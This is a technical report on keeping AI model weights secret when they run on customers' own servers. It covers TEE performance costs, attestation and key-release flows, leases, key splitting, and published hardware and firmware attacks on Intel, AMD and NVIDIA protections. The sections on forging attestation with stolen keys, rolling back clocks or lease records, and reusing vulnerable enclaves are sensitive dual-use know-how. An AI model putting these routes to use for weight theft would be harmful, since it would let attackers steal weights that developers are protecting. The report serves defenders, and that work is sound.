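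Where a reproducible build isn't possible, the parties can use tools to compare the finished file with the source, or ask an independent organisation to build it. NVIDIA is less strict than the 2025 guide, and writes that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measurements and network rules without unrestricted access to each other's source. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. That may suit companies protecting trade secrets, but the bank must then rely on the developer's signature for code it has not read.

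### How much speed protection costs

Studies from 2026 report that running a model in protected mode reduces its speed by anywhere from almost nothing to half. Most of the variation comes from the software that serves the model.

| Study | Hardware | Model and number of weights | Setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | Standard software, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
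| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | Adapted software, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Adapted software, answers of 2,048 tokens, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | The same, but with answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 397 billion | Adapted software, 4–256 requests at once | 1–7.5% |

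The main processor directs a GPU by sending it commands, and in protected mode each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid express the added time per token step as

added time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands per step, which was predicted to add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole list of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test program, recording cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

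Protected mode can also make the CPU wait for each finished token before it prepares the next step, which leaves the GPU idle. Engineers at NVIDIA and elsewhere have changed some serving programs so that a separate worker waits instead. Verma and Drean found that without such changes, each token took about 30% longer on a busy service and more than twice as long on one with few users. The changes cut the delay to as little as 1%.

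Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the H100 in Google's cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for a model of 7 billion weights and by 17.5% for one of 30 billion. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, protected service. With the larger model, the protected service also reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests, so a site that planned capacity from a quiet day could run short on a busy one. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a model of 8 billion weights on the newer H200 and found that the performance loss shrank as prompts got longer and more were processed together.

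Using several GPUs adds a slowdown that better software can't fully remove. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. They halved the slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 by using four GPUs instead of eight, while keeping 94% of the speed. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption is the main cause, because they measured almost the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt this traffic. They suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

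These results come largely from companies with an interest in them. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells protected AI services. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the loss in its own results averages nearly 4% across the 14 settings. Even so, with losses of only a few percent, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave valuable weights unprotected. Protection reduces training performance more, by 10–13% in Asad and Grunseid's main tests and 18–32% in Verma and Drean's.

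### Whom the available systems protect

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can hide the weights from the site, the users' data from the developer, or both. Companies use much the same hardware for these purposes, so a developer needs to check which purpose a product serves.

Cohere's encrypted Model Vault is designed to protect customers' prompts and answers. The user's software encrypts each prompt with a key created inside the TEE, so neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompt or the answer. Load balancers and other machines along the way handle only encrypted text, though the timing and size of messages are still visible to them. Cohere operates the service itself and does not offer the vault as a way to give model weights to a distrustful customer.

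NVIDIA's reference design is intended to protect both the developer and the customer when a model runs on the customer's premises. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the software inside the virtual machine, and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer controls who may submit questions, where answers may go and what the system may log. The customer's platform staff keep the server running but should never see the weights, the key or the decrypted memory. They can still switch the server off, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not prevent that.

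The protection isn't quite equal, though. NVIDIA says the design does not stop a malicious virtual machine supplied by the developer, so the bank has to rely on its network rules and audits to keep such a machine from sending out customers' data. The developer is responsible for securing the software it supplies.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested setup that uses software from the security company Fortanix, AMD's SEV-SNP and an RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for many AI models that businesses use but far too little for a model the size of Kimi K3. For larger models, NVIDIA supports protected servers with eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

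Some developers already run closed models in protected hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect both weights and business data on Dell's systems, and Deepgram, which does the same for voice models in regulated industries. Google's plan to run Gemini on customers' premises also relies on Blackwell GPUs to protect both the prompts and the model, according to NVIDIA. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, the protection on NVIDIA GPUs is mainly for users' privacy.

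Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues want protected hardware to be used more widely, and ranked its use for weights, code and data fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a TEE. It provides versions of addition and multiplication, written here as ⊕ and ⊗, that work on encrypted numbers:

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) ≈ a + b and Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) ≈ a × b,

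where Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. The results are approximate in CKKS, the method that researchers mostly use for language models. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for AI models at the required scale and speed.

Running a model on encrypted data has become much faster since. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, needs about 2 trillion arithmetic operations to process the prompt, and an H100 can do these in roughly a hundredth of a second. The best single-GPU result is therefore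 still about 10,000 times slower, and it covers only reading the prompt. Each further token of the answer needs another pass through the model.

One cause is that CKKS provides only addition and multiplication. Language models also use exponentials, division and square roots, which engineers must replace with long polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's limited precision. After a certain number of multiplications, the computer must run a slow refresh, called bootstrapping, before it can continue.

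Both systems also leave the developer's weights unprotected. They encrypt the user's prompt, but the server holds the weights in readable form. Encrypting the weights as well would make the calculation far larger. In *Cachemir* (2026), another system for running Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and takes up to 29 megabytes. At that size, the model's 8 billion weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes. The answers would also be encrypted under the developer's key, so the bank would have to send every token to the developer for decryption.

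## Deciding when a copy may run: key release, expiry and revocation

The encrypted weights on the bank's disk stay unreadable until a key broker releases the key to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer's best chance to refuse to let the model run is before the key is released. After that, the developer can end the model's use only if the program in the TEE stops by itself when its permission expires.

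### One authorisation, step by step

Suppose the bank wants to start the model. The developer has already built and signed the program that will run in the TEE, encrypted the weights, and loaded the key into a key service with the conditions for releasing it, as NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that this key is commonly a master key. It unlocks a separate data key for the weights, as in CryptoTensors.

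The bank starts the program in a TEE, which requests the key. The service replies with a nonce, a new random number that it will accept only once, and the TEE must include this number in its evidence. Without a nonce, an administrator could record the evidence from the unaltered program on Monday, start an altered program on Tuesday and send in Monday's recording. The nonce prevents this replay attack because the recording contains Monday's number and the service will accept only the new one.

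The hardware then signs a statement containing the nonce, the measurements of the software and a public key that the TEE has just created. The signature stops the administrator from sending a false description of the machine. The GPU must also supply evidence tied to the same nonce. Otherwise the administrator could connect a GPU with its protections switched off and submit an old report from when they were on.

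A program called the verifier checks the signatures and compares the evidence with values that the developer has approved. NVIDIA lists what the verifier should reject, including unexpected firmware, unexpected software measurements, disabled security features and revoked certificates. The comparison catches a loading program with a few extra lines that write the weights to disk. It also catches a genuine program running on a chip whose firmware has a known flaw, if someone has removed that firmware from the approved list.

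In NVIDIA's sequence, the broker checks who is asking for the key as well as whether the evidence matches. Matching evidence is not enough because a thief who has copied the encrypted files could rent a genuine protected server elsewhere and run the developer's own program on it, unaltered. Every measurement would match, and the thief could use the model, though still not copy the weights. To confirm who is asking, the broker could, for example, keep a list of the chips at each customer's site and remove a customer's chips from it when the contract ends.

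If the broker approves, it encrypts the data key with the public key from the evidence, so that only that launch can decrypt it. This defeats a relay attack, in which someone passes the nonce to an honest TEE and forwards its evidence as their own, because the attacker can't decrypt the key they receive. It also defeats most replays of old evidence, because the matching private key disappeared when the earlier launch ended. The nonce still matters if an attacker has extracted an old private key through a flaw that the site has since fixed.

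Finally, the TEE decrypts the weights in its protected memory. Common encryption methods also detect changes to the file, so an administrator can't substitute altered weights that make the model misbehave. The program starts accepting questions only after decryption.

This depends on the service doing its checks correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service validates the hardware's signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the program with a malicious one and still receive the key.

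### Where to keep the key service

With a key service, a person can decrypt the model by satisfying the service's policy, without knowing the key. Anyone who can change the policy can therefore decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the service, which differ mainly in who can change the policy.

The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. Some of these services can already check evidence from a TEE. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account at AWS could find the encrypted weights in the developer's storage, look up which master key protects them, and gain permission to decrypt with one edit to the key's policy. The service would then decrypt on request without requiring evidence, so the attacker wouldn't need to break a chip or forge evidence. The cloud provider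 could do the same without stealing an account, since it runs the service and has physical access to the machines.

A developer can instead run the service on its own machines, which takes the cloud provider and the cloud account out of the decision. An attacker could still edit the policy by stealing the account of one of the developer's own administrators, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this option eliminates that risk. The developer also has to secure a connection across the internet, protect the keys and write software that validates the evidence correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the last two challenging engineering tasks.

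The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE that runs the model. The service creates the key there and the key never leaves, which is in effect what RAND requires for its two highest security levels. But many TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the machine restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that is always on and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut could then destroy the only key, so the developer would need several such machines or a way to send a newly encrypted copy of the model.

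In NVIDIA's reference design, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key service on the customer's premises. According to NVIDIA, the developer controls the policy for the model's key, and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. Pattern Labs and Anthropic object to such arrangements when only software enforces the policy, because whoever runs the host could use the key. The design is safer if the key is kept in a sealed device like the ones banks use for PINs. Fortanix (2026), whose key service NVIDIA used in its tested setup, advertises certification to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard that requires protection against physical tampering.

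Developers that rent machines now have more choice over who holds their encryption keys. In October 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that its customers could encrypt stored data with keys from a system they already run, such as their own hardware module or a service in another cloud. The company that stores the encrypted files then doesn't hold the key. This doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. CoreWeave has announced plans to extend NVIDIA's hardware protection for that purpose.

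### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default. Staff or an automatic system connect it only when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. If a model restarts once a month and the service is connected for ten minutes each time, an attacker on the network can reach it for two hours a year instead of 8,760. An unplanned connection is also a warning sign. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key, wherever the service is.

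However, an attacker who already controls an approver's account can wait for the next connection. The arrangement also makes the model less reliable, because if a server crashes at night, the model stays down until somebody brings the service up. A hospital may not accept that. For ordinary business use, Fortanix instead runs several copies of its service together so that key release "never becomes a single point of failure", but this gives an intruder more machines to attack.

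A developer could keep the decryption key offline and still require frequent renewals of permission, because a program that already has the key doesn't need it again to continue. The renewals could come from a second service, always connected, that can only sign short extensions. An attacker who took over this second service could prolong existing runs but couldn't decrypt a stolen copy.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

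Developers, cloud companies and customers currently have to agree on release conditions separately for each product. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected AI services, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for writing these conditions down. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas the standard "protects the model from the customer" (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

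The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, describes the manifest, a file that accompanies the encrypted model. The manifest identifies the exact weights, lists the measurements of every program allowed to run them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must provide, including whether a GPU must supply its own. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which operates the key service, both sign the manifest. An optional link to a separate standard for signing models lets a customer check who published the weights.

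Key release follows the sequence already described, from a single-use challenge to a key sealed to one launch. As an extra precaution, the broker stores the identity of the manifest it should apply and ignores any other that arrives with a request. Otherwise a site could send an old manifest whose two signatures are still valid but which approves a program since found to be faulty.

A demonstration that anyone can run creates a manifest, signs it with both parties' keys and makes two requests to a broker. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the first request, which contained an approved measurement. It refused the second because that request contained a changed measurement that was not on the list.

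The demonstration shows that the broker's program compares measurements correctly, but not whether the hardware would keep the weights secret. Help Net Security points out that the broker and the protected program both run in one ordinary process on one computer. The evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. The demonstration loads no weights and doesn't test the sealing of the key.

OPAQUE also supplies 91 test cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, control of the key while the model runs, and the records that link a modified model to its original. OPAQUE's software passes all of them, but the company wrote both the tests and the software, and the Agentic AI Foundation article calls the result a self-test, not independent certification. The tests use made-up certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and skip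 the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. They will mainly help other companies that write their own versions and want them to behave the same way.

The hardware trials are better evidence, though OPAQUE's own account is the only source for them. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel protected servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files, but matching builds can still share a flaw. A developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

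Some limits would remain even if every test passed on real hardware. Approving a program in the manifest also approves any function it has for exporting the weights. Help Net Security notes that a signature an attacker makes with a key extracted from the chip looks the same as one the chip made. The double signature protects only the manifest, so whoever controls the custodian's broker could change which manifest it applies or replace the program that does the checking. Either change would let the attack with the stolen administrator account work again.

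### Approval by several key holders

Splitting the key removes this dependence on one account. In a k-of-n scheme, n holders each have a share of the key, and any k of them can recover it together. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. When k is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on that line. Two shares determine the line and therefore the key, while one share leaves every height possible.

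Take a key that is just the number 7, and let any two of three holders recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The key is the value at x = 0. The first holder receives f(1) = 10, the second receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and the third receives f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. To recover the key, the first two holders subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the first share to get the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third holders find that two steps change the value by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, so one step is again 3 and the key is again 7.

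The first holder's share shows only that the key plus the slope equals 10. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Since the developer chose the slope at random, the share gives no information about the key, and more computing power wouldn't change that. For larger groups, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. For a real 256-bit key, the developer replaces 11 with a prime larger than any possible key.

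The choice of k and n affects both the risk of theft and reliability. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining any one holder's share, each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a site needs the key, and all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Attacker obtains the key | Site cannot get the key when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 3 holders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
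| All 3 of 3 holders | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three key shares makes both theft and outages less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely but would cause frequent outages. The figures are too optimistic if the holders share a weakness, such as the same cloud company's login system, because one break-in could expose all the shares.

If the holders combine their shares on an employee's laptop, malicious software there can take the whole key. A safer design gives each holder its own broker. Each broker independently checks the TEE's evidence and seals its share to that launch, and the TEE combines the shares. An attacker who edits one broker's policy then gets only one share, which is useless on its own. The developer, which created the key, must also destroy its own complete copy or guard it separately.

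A simpler alternative keeps the whole key in one service and requires k signatures before anyone can release it or edit the policy. This would have stopped the attacker with the stolen administrator account, but it would not stop someone who breaks into the service and takes the key.

### Leases and how long misuse can last

Refusing future key requests does not stop a model that is already running. If a bank hosts the model and never restarts its server, the model could keep running for months after the developer withdraws permission. The developer could send a shutdown message, but the bank controls the network and can block it.

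A lease avoids this problem because it expires unless the developer renews it. The developer revokes permission by not renewing, and a site that blocks the connection only cuts off its own renewals. The Weight Custody Manifest uses this method, and requires the protected program to stop answering and wipe the key if it doesn't renew within a set interval. A licence check in ordinary software works on the same principle, but the administrator can delete it. Deleting the check from a program in a TEE changes the program's measurement, so the broker will refuse the key at the next start.

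The longest time that an unauthorised run can last is

T = D + R,

where D is the time from the start of the misuse until the developer detects it and stops renewing, and R is the time left on the lease at that moment. In the worst case the developer renewed just before finding out, and R is the full length of the lease.

At a connected site, renewal is automatic and leases can be as short as an hour. At a disconnected ministry, someone has to carry in each renewal, for example as a signed file on a disk. The table assumes the developer needs ten days to detect misuse, and that the ministry renews halfway through each lease so that a late courier doesn't immediately stop the model.

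| | One-day lease | 30-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unauthorised run | 11 days | 40 days |
| Deliveries in a year | 730 | 24 |
| Longest delay before the model stops | 12 hours | 15 days |

The one-day lease cuts the longest unauthorised run by almost three-quarters, but two deliveries a day are hardly practical, and a snowstorm could shut the model down. The 30-day lease is workable but leaves more than a month for misuse. Google lets its partners run disconnected for a full year. If the permission lasted that long, R alone could be a year.

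Detection time also depends on the lease, because the courier who brings a renewal may be the only person who takes the logs out. Suppose misuse begins just after a 30-day lease starts. The courier collects the logs on day 15, and the developer needs a week to read them. If the courier also delivers a routine renewal on day 15, the developer finds the misuse on day 22, but the new lease runs until day 45. If the developer reads the logs before renewing, it can withhold the renewal and let the old lease end on day 30. Reading the logs first ends the copy's permission to run 15 days sooner and requires no extra journeys, though it leaves eight days for a renewal to arrive instead of 15.

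A lease does not stop misuse that the developer never notices, because the developer will keep renewing the lease. The formula also does not cover the dispute over whether a developer should be able to stop a ministry's model at all.

Designers sometimes add a grace period for network failures. Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a small project's general specification for permissions, lets a holder renew for a limited time after a lease lapses, but the holder must contact the issuer before getting access. A developer that lets its model keep answering during a grace period has to add that time to T.

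### Clocks and restarts

An administrator could get around a lease, or an ordinary licence with an end date, by setting back the clock. A virtual machine often gets its time from the hypervisor, and the Agentic AI Foundation article says that deployment teams must supply a suitable time source themselves.

Recent server processors can give a protected machine a counter that the hypervisor can't alter. It measures only elapsed time, so the broker should grant a duration, such as 24 hours, rather than an end date. The program should start counting when it sends its request. If it started when the reply arrived, an administrator could collect several renewals in advance and deliver them one by one after the developer had stopped issuing them. An administrator might also freeze the machine and wake it months later. If the counter stops during the freeze, the program still runs for no more than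 24 hours in total, but some of those hours may fall after the contract has ended. A connected program can prevent this by asking an outside service to sign the date together with a fresh nonce. An isolated site needs a clock with its own battery inside a sealed device.

At a connected site, restarts help the developer because the key is lost from memory when the machine turns off. The bank then has to repeat the whole authorisation, and the broker can refuse. At an isolated site, the key service must be on the premises and keep a record, across restarts, of how much of the lease the model has used. If the record is on a disk, the administrator can copy the disk on the first day of a 30-day lease and restore the copy on the 29th, so that the record again shows 29 days left. Encrypting and signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is also validly encrypted and signed.

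The remedy is a counter that can only go up, kept in tamper-resistant hardware. Each time the program saves the record, it raises the counter and stores the new number in the record. After a restart, it refuses any record with a number lower than the counter's. The program should also mark each hour as used before the hour begins. Otherwise an administrator could cut the power just before every save and get almost an hour of unrecorded use each time.

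### Old versions and models already in memory

An administrator can try the same trick with software. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in its loading program that lets a crafted request take control of the TEE. It issues a corrected version, but the bank keeps the old file. If the broker still accepts the old measurement, the administrator can start the flawed version, pass every check without forging anything, and then use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). The developer must remove the old measurement from the approved list as soon as sites have moved to the new program. Removing it earlier would stop every site that hasn't updated, but the attack remains possible until it is removed.

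The same applies to chip firmware. NVIDIA says that isolated sites must store the reference values for GPUs in advance, since the verifier can't fetch them. A stored list can't reflect flaws found after it was stored, and an administrator may prefer not to install a newer list. The developer can give the list its own expiry date, after which the local verifier approves nothing until a new list arrives. The site then depends on another delivery, though the courier can bring the list with the lease.

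A site may want to keep an old version of the model that answers questions a newer version refuses. If each version has its own key, the developer can retire a version by deleting its key from the service.

None of these changes affects a model already in memory. A program that passed the checks in March keeps running even if the developer removed its measurement from the list in April. Developers can require new evidence at every renewal, so that a site running an outdated program loses its permission when the current lease ends. NVIDIA's tested setup sends regular signals called attestation heartbeats, which operators monitor. A missing heartbeat can alert the developer, but it won't stop the model unless the program also has an instruction to shut down.

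When shutting down, the program has to erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because the model can keep answering without the key while the weights are in the GPUs' memory. It also has to erase any copies of the weights in the main processor's memory. Siddique warns that a Python program's record of deleting a key does not prove that the bytes are gone from memory. The hardware keeps the administrator from reading any leftover data for as long as its protection holds.

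## How hardware protection is broken, and designs meant to resist it

When a bank or ministry runs a model on its own server, the chip that hides the weights from its administrators is in its own building. In a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker must get past guards and cameras and finish tampering with a server before anybody notices. A customer that owns its server can move it to a workbench, spend months on it, ruin it and buy another. The customer also runs the operating system, so it can change the software to help the attack. Most customers would never try this, but a developer with copies at many sites depends on none of them doing so.

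### What the chip makers promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA built their trusted execution environments (TEEs) to withstand hostile software. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), all three promise that protected data stay secret even after an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) points out that AMD's design also treats the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted, so malicious firmware should not expose protected data.

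Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks, such as attaching equipment to the machine, from their security guarantees. Intel states that the memory encryption in its servers provides limited secrecy against such attacks and does not prevent an attacker from changing the data or restoring an older version. The method Asad and Grunseid describe for detecting altered memory may therefore fail against someone with physical access to the motherboard.

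These exclusions make sense in a cloud company's data centre, where the operator guards the machines and has a reputation to lose. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) observes that many customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. A developer that sends closed weights to a customer's premises is in the same position. It relies on the chip to restrict what the operator can do, even though the chip's maker assumes the operator will protect the chip.

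### Three attacks on memory

A server's main memory consists of modules that plug into the motherboard, so everything the processor stores there travels along wires that a person can reach. The processor encrypts the data before sending it. In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

The attacks exploit a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. If P is the data, a the address and k the key, the processor stores

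C = E(k, a, P).

The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext C. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value recurs, and can gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted values to real ones. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this by including a number n that changed with every write, so C = E(k, a, n, P) differed each time. Intel dropped this protection when it moved its TEE to servers, because it wanted to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

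Two of the attacks in the table broke SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The third also broke the newer systems that AI services use.

| Attack | Access and cost of equipment | Affected products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard; under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including Intel signing keys |
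| WireTap | Physical access; under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon chips, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from software inside an AMD TEE |

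Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. That is an obstacle for a visiting technician but not for a site operator, which already controls the operating system.

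Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment from second-hand parts and believe a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack them this way. The Intel machine the researchers attacked was fully updated and passed Intel's own trustworthiness checks. They conclude that the weakness affects nearly all server TEEs on sale at the time.

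The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and repeats that the company does not cover such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar reply about attackers who make the processor treat two addresses as one. Intel recommends an optional integrity check on its newer processors, which helps against that kind of attack but not against someone who only watches the encrypted traffic.

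An update can't repair the underlying weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them this, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also calls it unrealistic to wait for a thorough hardware fix. Any TEE a developer sends to a customer today will probably have this weakness for as long as it stays in service.

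### How one stolen key creates a false machine

An attacker who can read a server's memory may get the weights directly, because in NVIDIA's design the main processor decrypts them before passing them to the GPU. An attestation key is even more useful, because an attacker who has one no longer needs a TEE.

Suppose a thief has copied a developer's encrypted weights and has extracted the signing key from a second-hand Intel server. On an ordinary computer, the thief writes a false statement that the approved program is running in a TEE, then signs it with the stolen key. The statement contains the right software measurement, which is not secret; the key broker's fresh random number; and the thief's own public key. It passes the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the key to the weights with the thief's public key and sends it to the thief, who can then decrypt the weights.

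All the broker's checks depend on the signature coming from a chip that reports accurately. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, and the fresh number doesn't stop a thief who can sign new statements.

An ordinary computer has no protected GPU, so Chuang and colleagues passed the GPU check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran AI software, including a front end for a language model, that appeared to have NVIDIA's TEE protection but had none. They did not need to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip.

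**A list of known machines** limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Each Intel or AMD server processor has a unique identifier, and the maker's certificate ties the signing key to it, so a thief who steals one chip's key can impersonate only that chip. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief can buy one and attack it at home, but if the broker accepts only the 200 processors that the developer has approved, the thief has to get access to one of those.

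Sakurai's system puts such lists into practice. The organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the server's identifier, and the broker compares the certificate with the identifier. This added about five milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel servers. Intel offers a similar certificate of ownership for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Sakurai's version works across brands and lets an organisation withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

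Sakurai assumes, however, that the attacker can't physically reach the organisation's machines. A list of approved chips protects a developer whose model runs in a well-guarded cloud against a thief with a server at home. It offers much less protection against a bank that attacks its own server, because that server is on the list. The bank could extract the key from an approved chip and use it to impersonate that chip, and the identifier would match.

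**Revocation** works only after someone finds out which key the attacker has. The chip maker can then revoke the key's certificate, or the developer can remove the chip from its list, and the broker will refuse the chip's next request. If the attack leaves no trace, neither has a reason to act. A broker might notice a chip requesting the weights more often than its site should need, but an attacker can avoid this by requesting them only once.

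**Site inspection** addresses the danger from the operator more directly. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Before adding a machine, members may visit it in person or attach a radio tag that shows signs of tampering, and a majority must vote to accept it. Sakurai considers these measures costly. They establish where a machine was on the day of the visit. A seal on the case could reveal that somebody opened it afterwards, but the weights may already be gone by the next visit. To prevent the attack, the developer would need its own guards or a room that the customer can't enter alone.

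### Software flaws, side channels and slow patches

Researchers have also found several attacks that use software alone, which the chip makers' exclusions don't cover. These attacks matter even more at connected sites, because an intruder on the network may be able to use them without entering the building.

AMD designed its signing keys so that an old flaw would not endanger updated machines. Each firmware version v gets a key derived from a secret value sᵥ. In simplified form, the values make a chain that begins with a root seed, s₂₅₅, burned into the chip:

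sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ),

where H is a hash function. A chip running version 20 can calculate the value for version 19, but it can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 21. If attackers steal the key from version 20, the developer can require version 21 and their forgeries stop working.

This depends on nobody learning s₂₅₅, from which anyone can calculate every other value. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, known as Milan, using only software. Their attacker has administrator control of the server and its firmware, as a site operator does by default. Anyone who has s₂₅₅ can sign a report that claims any firmware version, including one that AMD hasn't yet released, so requiring the latest update gives no protection against that chip.

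Part of the attack exploits a weakness that AMD had mentioned in 2021 without giving details. Shen and Qin told AMD in January 2026 that attackers could use it, and AMD published a notice in May. Shen and Qin reported the second part, the theft of the seed itself, in April. Most of the remedies they suggest require changes to the chip or its permanent start-up code, which AMD can't alter in processors it has already sold. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a cautious developer could limit keys to machines with newer processors.

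Schlüter and colleagues broke SEV-SNP by altering the motherboard's start-up firmware, which let them read and change a protected machine's memory, forge its attestation, and switch on a debugging mode that should have been impossible to hide. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it. Their attack contradicts AMD's promises more plainly than the interposer attacks do, because AMD explicitly says that customers need not trust this firmware.

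AMD describes a side-channel attack, PowerHooK, that used the processor's own power readings to recover parts of an encryption key. The company considers it a new way of exploiting known weaknesses. Another attack, TDXRay, traced which parts of memory a program used inside Intel's TDX. AMD's *TDXRay* classes such techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 side-channel attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by watching changes in encrypted memory.

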